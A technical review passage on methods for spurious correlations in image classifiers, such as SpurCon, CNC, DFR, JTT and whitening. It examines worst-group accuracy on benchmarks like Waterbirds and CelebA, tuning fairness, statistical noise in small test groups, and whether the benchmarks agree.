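| DFR with inferred groups | 82.2 / 87.2 | 58.6 / 69.3 | 26.9 / 61.2 |
| Contrastive adapters | 77.7 / 86.1 | 50.8 / 67.2 | 24.6 / 68.3 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 / 94.5 | 73.0 / 80.7 | 65.0 / 80.3 |

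The fairest test of SpurCon's contrastive loss is a comparison with reweighted regression, which uses the same embeddings and inferred attributes. Reweighting alone achieves 73% of SpurCon's gain over plain regression on Waterbirds, 95% on CheXpert and 90% on ISIC 2020. SpurCon beats reweighting by 2.0 points on CheXpert, or about eight images if the worst group is one of the two with 416 test images. It leads by 7.7 points on Waterbirds, but there it also learns from species labels, which contain much more information about the birds than the two class labels do.

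ISIC 2020 tests class imbalance more than reliance on rulers. Benign lesions make up 98.2% of the test images, so a classifier that always predicted "benign" would match the plain regression's result. The test set has only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler and 88 without, so a few images can change the ranking of the methods.

### Why contrastive adapters did worse in later papers

In SpurCon's comparison, contrastive adapters score below a reweighted logistic regression on all three datasets. You et al. also got lower results for contrastive adapters than the original paper reported. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of contrastive adapters in each paper.

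| Dataset and encoder | Original, 2022 | CFR paper, 2024 | SpurCon paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 83.7% | 69.9% | – |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 86.9% | 86.1% | – |
| Waterbirds, CLIP version not given | – | – | 77.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 64.0% | – |
| CelebA, ViT | 84.6% | 76.1% | – |

Tuning probably explains much of the difference. The 2024 ResNet-50 adapter averages 70.5% accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 89.4% in the original. An adapter that failed only on minority groups would still have a high average, so this one seems to have done poorly on every group. SpurCon's comparison used inferred groups for validation too, whereas Zhang and Ré chose their settings with true validation groups. The 77.7% also has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the adapters and the reweighted regression (79.4%) are about equal on Waterbirds.

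On the medical datasets, *SpurCon* and both regressions use BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text, while the contrastive adapters use ordinary CLIP. The difference in encoders may not fully explain the results, since You and colleagues reached 64.1% with CFR and 68.1% with DFR on their CheXpert task using ordinary CLIP, compared with 49.6% for contrastive adapters.

The inferred groups also differ. The regression's weights are based on 40 expert labels, which identify medical devices in CheXpert almost perfectly. The contrastive adapters have to find the relevant images using ordinary CLIP's predictions or clusters, and if CLIP can't recognise a collapsed lung, its errors provide little information about devices. The 20-point gap on CheXpert therefore doesn't show that reweighting is better than contrastive training. To separate these causes, researchers would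 need to run contrastive adapters on BiomedCLIP embeddings with SpurCon's attribute labels.

### What a frozen encoder cannot supply

An adapter can only use information that is in the embedding. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter has a worst-group accuracy of 39.2% on the satellite images of FMoW, compared with 41.3% for a plain adapter. On CivilComments-WILDS, with embeddings from the language model GPT-Neo, the contrastive adapter has a worst-group accuracy of 50.1% and an average accuracy of 54.2%. CNC, which retrains a BERT model, gets 68.9% and 81.7%. The encoders differ, so freezing may not be the only cause of the gap, but the contrastive loss didn't make up for weak embeddings.

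Missing training examples are a separate problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the embedding of each composite with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The cosine similarity averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, but only 0.66 for DINOv2, which trains on images alone. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, then, the object and the background contribute almost separately to the embedding. A small network could in principle remove the background's part, but if every waterbird in the training set is on water, the labels don't show which part to remove.

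They solve this by retraining the encoder before applying it to the task. For each object, they average the frozen encoder's embeddings of that object on many random backgrounds, then train the encoder to produce this average whatever the background. A linear probe on the new encoder exceeds 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even when the training set has no minority examples. The method needs cut-out objects, though about 50 are nearly enough. It also depends on using the averages as targets. When they used one arbitrary vector per class instead, the encoder still reached 90.2% on artificial composites but only 11.7% on a test with real photographs.

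### Newer models and cheaper probes

For some tasks, better pretrained models have made a second stage almost unnecessary. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with zero-shot classification. Without any training on CelebA, the SigLIP models average 87.0% worst-group accuracy on it, and the best reaches 89.2%, slightly above CNC and Group DRO. On Waterbirds, however, Zaazou and Thomas report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 50.9% for SigLIP 2, no better than the 51.3% of their CLIP model, possibly because captions often mention blond hair but rarely use the word "waterbird".

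Sarridis and colleagues also used UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model about the type of car. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. When only the model size changed, scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points on average but lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 4.2 points. More training data and better filtering were more reliable signs of robustness than model size. Comparing worst-group accuracies directly is therefore a better way to choose an encoder to freeze.

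Other recent methods edit the embeddings without a contrastive loss. *PRISM* (2025) uses a language model to guide a projection that reduces spurious information in CLIP embeddings. *HSFM* (2026) shifts training embeddings in directions that help a linear classifier on hard examples. This improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and a modified CelebA. When an image generator decoded the shifted embeddings of waterbirds on water, the pictures showed waterbirds on land.

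An even simpler step is to whiten the representations before fitting a linear probe, which removes correlations between their entries and gives every direction the same variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why this can help. The usual penalty on squared weights is equivalent to

$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

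where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the representations along direction $j$ and $v_j$ measures how strongly that direction affects the scores. A direction with 100 times the variance costs a hundredth as much to use. If the background varies more than the bird, the probe prefers the background, and whitening removes this preference.

Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without any group labels. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the spurious negation words may not correspond to high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on each dataset first, so the gain on frozen CLIP embeddings could differ. Testing whitening on those embeddings takes little enough compute to do before training a contrastive adapter.

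## Checking that the second stage worked

Worst-group accuracy can rise after a second stage because the network relies less on the shortcut, because researchers tuned the new method more carefully than the baselines, or because of chance in a small test group. Tuning alone can make a large difference. For example, results for contrastive adapters on the same dataset differed by up to 26 points between papers.

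### An evaluation procedure

1. Set aside group-labelled data in two parts, a validation set for choosing settings and a test set that stays unused until the end. If a method also fits weights to group-labelled examples, as last-layer retraining does, take those examples from the validation set, so that every method has the same number of labels.
2. Give every method the same number of validation queries. Each look at the validation accuracy of a trained network is a query, including the checks after each epoch that decide when to stop.
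3. Run three baselines with the same budget: plain ERM, last-layer retraining, and cross-entropy training that gives equal weight to the groups inferred for the contrastive method. The last one shows what the contrastive loss adds to balancing.
4. Retrain the chosen settings with several random seeds. For CNC, repeat both stages, because the inferred groups vary too.
5. Report worst-group and average accuracy with their spread over seeds, and the accuracy and size of every test group.

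Equal tuning budgets matter because some methods are harder to tune than others. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) gave each method 50 tuning runs and compared the five best runs of each. Worst-group accuracy varied less across these five runs for methods that use group labels, so a smaller search would have hurt their results less. Of the hyperparameters, the learning rate mattered most. The stopping point also matters, because worst-group accuracy peaked early in training and then declined with class reweighting, group reweighting and group DRO. Training on a subset with groups of equal size was more stable.

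Comparing more settings on the validation set also inflates the best score more by chance. Suppose 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 88.5% on waterbirds on land. The validation set has 133 such images, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 6 points above its true accuracy, and the best of five about 3 points above. The real inflation is smaller because every setting is scored on the same images, but a separate test set is still needed to avoid it.

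### How noisy worst-group accuracy is

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ test images has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Only the images in the worst group count towards $n$. CelebA has 19,962 test images, but only 180 show blond men, so $n$ is 180 when blond men are the worst group. The next table compares the standard error with gaps between published methods collected in *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own method, GAP, fine-tunes an ERM network using a penalty that is computed on group-labelled validation images and gives extra weight to rare groups. All values except the group sizes are in percentage points.

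| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the smallest test group | 642 | 180 |
| Effect of one image | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Standard error at CNC's accuracy | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 95% interval | ±2.5 | ±4.6 |
| CNC's lead over JTT | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute's lead over CNC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Group DRO's lead over CNC | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| DFR's lead over CNC | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GAP's lead over CNC | 5.3 | 1.4 |

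If two methods made independent errors, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.7 points on Waterbirds and 3.3 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, DFR and GAP lead CNC by too much for sampling noise alone to explain. On CelebA, only CNC's lead over JTT reaches two standard errors. GAP's 1.4-point lead on CelebA comes from classifying two or three more men correctly.

Two networks tested on the same images usually share many errors, which makes a direct comparison more precise. If $b$ images are classified correctly only by the first network and $c$ only by the second, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

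$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 12$ and $c = 9$ among the 180 blond men, the gap is 1.7 points and the standard error is 2.5 points. Papers rarely include the predictions needed for this calculation, though they would be easy to release.

Training with more seeds doesn't solve the problem of a small test group. CNC's CelebA result has a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three runs, and GAP's has a standard error of 0.3 over ten. Both describe variation between training runs, and every run is tested on the same 180 blond men. Averaging over runs reduces the sampling error from having so few test images only to the extent that the runs misclassify different images. At 90% accuracy, a standard error of half a point would require about 3,600 blond men in the test set. Papers also differ in whether the number after the ± sign is a standard deviation or a standard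 error. Rudner and colleagues, for example, convert CNC's standard deviation of 0.9 to a standard error of 0.5. Copying figures from different papers into one table can therefore make some methods look more stable than they are.

The lowest measured group accuracy tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy, and this bias grows with the number of groups. The Colored MNIST test set has 10,000 images in 25 groups, or about 400 per group. If the true accuracy were 80% in every group, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 2 points, and the lowest of the 25 would average about 76%. Worst-group accuracies are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of groups.

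*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a rise from 57.3% to 80.8% on Waterbirds after rebalancing on automatically detected examples. The experiment used only one dataset and one seed, as the paper states, but a gain of 23.5 points is far larger than sampling error. The result is much weaker evidence of how the method ranks against others, because the paper does not compare them under matched conditions.

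### Group labels hidden in the tuning

Methods that need no group labels for training, such as CNC and JTT, often still need them on the validation set for tuning. *Just Train Twice* reports that JTT and other methods lose much of their worst-group accuracy without these labels. On CelebA, Learning from Failure dropped from 77.2% to 24.4% when tuned for average accuracy instead. CVaR DRO, which minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of the training examples, dropped from 64.4% to 36.1%. Both fell below ERM's 47.2%. Tuning for average accuracy usually selected a weaker weight penalty and longer training, the conditions under which a network memorises the exceptions to the spurious correlation.

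When the validation set has no attribute labels, the accuracy of the worst class usually replaces worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compares methods for handling shifts between subgroups, uses it in that setting. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it to compare methods fairly without group labels.

Like class-balanced retraining, checking class accuracy works best when the validation set already balances the groups within each class. The Waterbirds validation set does, so a 40-point gain in accuracy on waterbirds on land raises the accuracy for all waterbirds by 20 points. In CelebA's, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men, so a 40-point gain on blond men raises the accuracy for all blond people by only 2.4 points, and a 2.5-point loss on blond women would cancel it.

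### Tuning with fewer labels

A small labelled set can be enough for choosing settings. JTT's accuracy on CelebA stayed high, at 82.2%, with only a twentieth of the validation set (993 images), although its accuracy on Waterbirds fell at the same fraction. A CelebA subset of that size would contain about nine blond men, so the accuracy measured on them has a standard error of around 13 points. Good settings must therefore have been easy to identify or chosen by luck. GAP also tunes on few examples, because it uses 85% of the validation set for fitting, which leaves about 20 waterbirds on land and 27 blond men for choosing settings.

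*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) varied the fraction of group labels available for tuning, and every method improved as the fraction grew. With no group labels for tuning, its own method did better than earlier ones, but not as well as it did with full worst-group tuning. In preliminary tests on bird images, *Just Mix Once* (2022) scored only about 5% below a fully tuned JTT when its final model was chosen by average accuracy.

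In experiments with 260 training points per run, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning on worst-group loss was unreliable, and it recommends using the overall loss when validation data are scarce. This advice seems opposed to that of *Just Train Twice* because the two findings concern different errors. Worst-group loss is noisy when the group is small, whereas average accuracy consistently favours the shortcut when the spurious correlation is strong.

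The unweighted mean of the group accuracies is a possible compromise. On the Waterbirds validation set, if every group's accuracy is 90%, the mean has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.6 for the accuracy of one of the small groups. However, the mean can rise even when worst-group accuracy falls. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, DFR raised the mean from 72.7% to 73.1% on a version of CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%.

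Even the mean fails if the groups are small enough. Most validation sets in that study had two images per minority group, so the measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In one task, the classifier had to predict whether a face was smiling, and the spurious attribute was the opacity of a watermark. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with true group labels and 40.8% with inferred ones, although only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. Less accurate labels can't plausibly explain a 36-point improvement, and the study attributes such fluctuations to the tiny validation groups.

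### Tuning with inferred groups

A biased first model can supply groups for validation as well as for training. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) sorts the validation examples by their true class $y$ and by the class $\hat{y}_b$ that the biased model predicts. For $K$ classes, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,\hat{y}_b} \text{Acc}(y, \hat{y}_b),$$

where $\text{Acc}(y, \hat{y}_b)$ is the new model's accuracy on the examples in that cell. Using the lowest cell instead of the average worked better for tasks with few classes.

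Garg and colleagues tested how well a similar score tracks true worst-group accuracy. Their classifier is a tree that sends easy and hard examples down different branches, and the score is the lowest validation accuracy of any branch. Across training epochs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on Colored MNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.71 on skin lesions and 0.43 on a version of MNIST without a clear shortcut.

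The score is better for ranking models than for estimating their accuracy. On CelebA it averaged 70.2% at the tree's second level, where the true worst-group test accuracy was 86.1%. Garg and colleagues also avoid reading too much into small differences. They let the tree grow as long as the score stays within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

of the best score so far, $p^*$, where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the size of the worst group. For 133 validation images at 88.5%, the margin is 5.4 points. Settings within that margin of each other are effectively tied, and the cheaper or more strongly regularised one is a reasonable choice.

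### Independent reruns of CNC

Many later tables that list CNC repeat the original figures. Garg and colleagues (June 2026) copied them for Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST. They ran CNC themselves on two other datasets, ISIC and Undersampled MNIST, using the official code and an automated search over its settings. ISIC contains skin-lesion photographs, some with a coloured patch. The task in Undersampled MNIST is to classify digits as 0–4 or 5–9, and the training set has only 5% of the usual number of eights. Standard deviations are in brackets.

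| Method | ISIC, AUROC on all images | ISIC, AUROC without patches | Undersampled MNIST, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.957 (0.002) | 0.922 | 93.9% (0.6) |
| JTT | 0.892 (0.005) | 0.862 | 92.2% (1.0) |
| CNC | 0.951 (0.008) | 0.915 | 92.8% (1.8) |
| DFR | 0.957 (0.006) | 0.922 | 97.1% (0.1) |
| Group DRO | 0.933 (0.005) | 0.923 | 96.8% (0.4) |

CNC scores slightly below ERM in every column, but by less than its own standard deviation. The ERM and group DRO figures come from the paper that introduced GEORGE, so differences in training code could explain gaps of this size. The search also ended at 17 examples per role, a contrastive weight of 0.75, a temperature of 0.1 and 32 batches per update. These are the same settings Zhang and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, and they may not be the best for lesions or digits.

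Neither dataset has the structure CNC was designed for. In ISIC, 7,420 benign training images have a patch, 9,861 have none, and all 1,843 malignant images have none. Predicting "benign" for images with a patch and "malignant" for the rest would be right on 48% of the images, while always predicting "benign" would be right on 90%. The patch makes some benign lesions easy to recognise, but a classifier must still learn to tell the other lesions apart. Since no malignant lesion has a patch, CNC has no examples that break the link between patches and benign lesions, and the test set can't reveal the error that matters, which is dismissing a malignant lesion because it has a patch.

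In undersampled MNIST, the eights are rare but don't share a misleading cue with the digits 0–4. ERM already gets most of them right, so its mistakes are a poor guide to which examples are eights. Garg and colleagues attribute their own score's poor performance there to this weak preference for a shortcut, which probably affects CNC's choice of pairs too. DFR's 97.1% shows that a better-balanced final layer could improve the result.

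*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.5% for CNC on the standard Waterbirds dataset. This is two points below the original result and far above the 2025 paper's ERM baseline of 64.9%, which supports the CNC paper's main claim. However, the standard deviation was 5.9 points, compared with 0.3 in the original, so roughly one run in six would fall below 81%. JTT reached 86.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, so it would have been the safer choice in this comparison for anyone training a single network.

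### Groups that are missing from training

Liu and colleagues also tested classifiers on groups that never occur in training. In one version of Waterbirds, no training images break the spurious correlation. In four versions of MetaShift, the dataset of cats and dogs, the training images differ progressively more from the test images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, 5% exceptions | Waterbirds, no exceptions | MetaShift, smallest shift | MetaShift, largest shift | MetaShift, average of four |
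|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% | 78.8% | 52.6% | 67.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 79.1% | 61.5% | 77.2% | 59.5% | 70.0% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 53.0% | 67.5% |
| CNC | 86.5% | 62.1% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% | – | – | – |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% | – | – | – |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% |

When no training image breaks the spurious correlation, CNC loses 24 points on Waterbirds. It still beats ERM by 16 points, which is surprising because no waterbird in the training set is on land, so the gain can't come from pairing the same kind of bird across backgrounds. It may come from stronger regularisation and the choice of settings, or from pairs that differ in some other cue. On MetaShift, CNC is no better than ERM on average, and it is three points worse under the largest shift.

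SupER, the method of Liu and colleagues, gets the missing information from CLIP. It prompts CLIP with the broader category, such as "a bird", and uses the image regions that CLIP associates with the prompt to separate features of the bird from features of the scene. The final classifier uses only the features of the bird. This method requires knowing what the classes have in common, but it doesn't need examples that break the spurious correlation.

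The main comparison on Spawrious, a dataset of dog images, includes ERM and methods that use group labels but leaves out CNC. In the simpler versions of the dataset, each class is paired with one background, while in the "many-to-many" versions several classes share several backgrounds. On the hardest many-to-many version, ERM reaches 50.7%, group DRO 49.9%, DFR 54.1% and SupER 79.9%. Upweighting rare groups gives the same results as ERM on all three many-to-many versions, presumably because the training groups are equally large.

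Changes within a group, like the ones Shen and colleagues tested, can also lower accuracy sharply. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a method called PDE slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original CelebA, but PDE's worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the authors changed the distribution within the minority group.

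### Has Waterbirds been overfitted?

Liu and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on the same few thousand images may have produced methods that suit Waterbirds but few other datasets. Their reason is that ERM trained and tested on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, yet several methods, including CNC, score higher on the full images, where the background can only hurt accuracy.

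That ceiling may be too low. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test with birds on a grey background and got 95.5%. The two experiments must differ in how they cut out the birds or trained the network. If the ceiling is 95.5%, no method in the comparison is suspiciously good. Testing on new photographs of waterbirds on land would be more informative than either ceiling.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

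A method that does well on one spurious-correlation benchmark may do badly on another, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure the same ability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the published results of 22 methods across benchmarks. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

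They propose three requirements for a benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To describe the problem, they compare an ERM network with one trained on the same data with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels of the worst test group} \mid \text{ERM network})}.$$

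A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. $K$ depends both on how often the attribute and class occur together and on how easily the network can learn each of them. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered $K$, and adding noise to the birds raised it.

The next table gives $K$, the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, and a score for the third requirement. That score is higher if agreement with other benchmarks falls faster as the difference in $K$ grows.

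| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |

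ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI fails the third. Averaging a method's results over MultiNLI and Waterbirds therefore mixes two different problems. MetaShift's low $K$ fits the finding that CNC gained nothing there, although Liu and colleagues used different versions of the dataset. Bell and colleagues also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark because its binary gender labels reinforce views that can harm people who don't fit them.

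For a new dataset, they recommend computing $K$, finding the benchmark with the closest value and using the method that does best on it. This did at least as well as two ways of averaging over benchmarks in five of eight tests. But compared with using group DRO everywhere, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.35 points on average, with individual results between −3.6 and +2.2.

$K$ may be more useful for deciding whether to run a second stage. If a reweighted network does no better than ERM on the worst group, the main difficulty may be something other than the spurious correlation, such as undersized classes or unfamiliar scenes. The calculation needs group labels, so it can't rule out a shortcut that nobody has identified, and Bell and colleagues found that errors in those labels make it less reliable.
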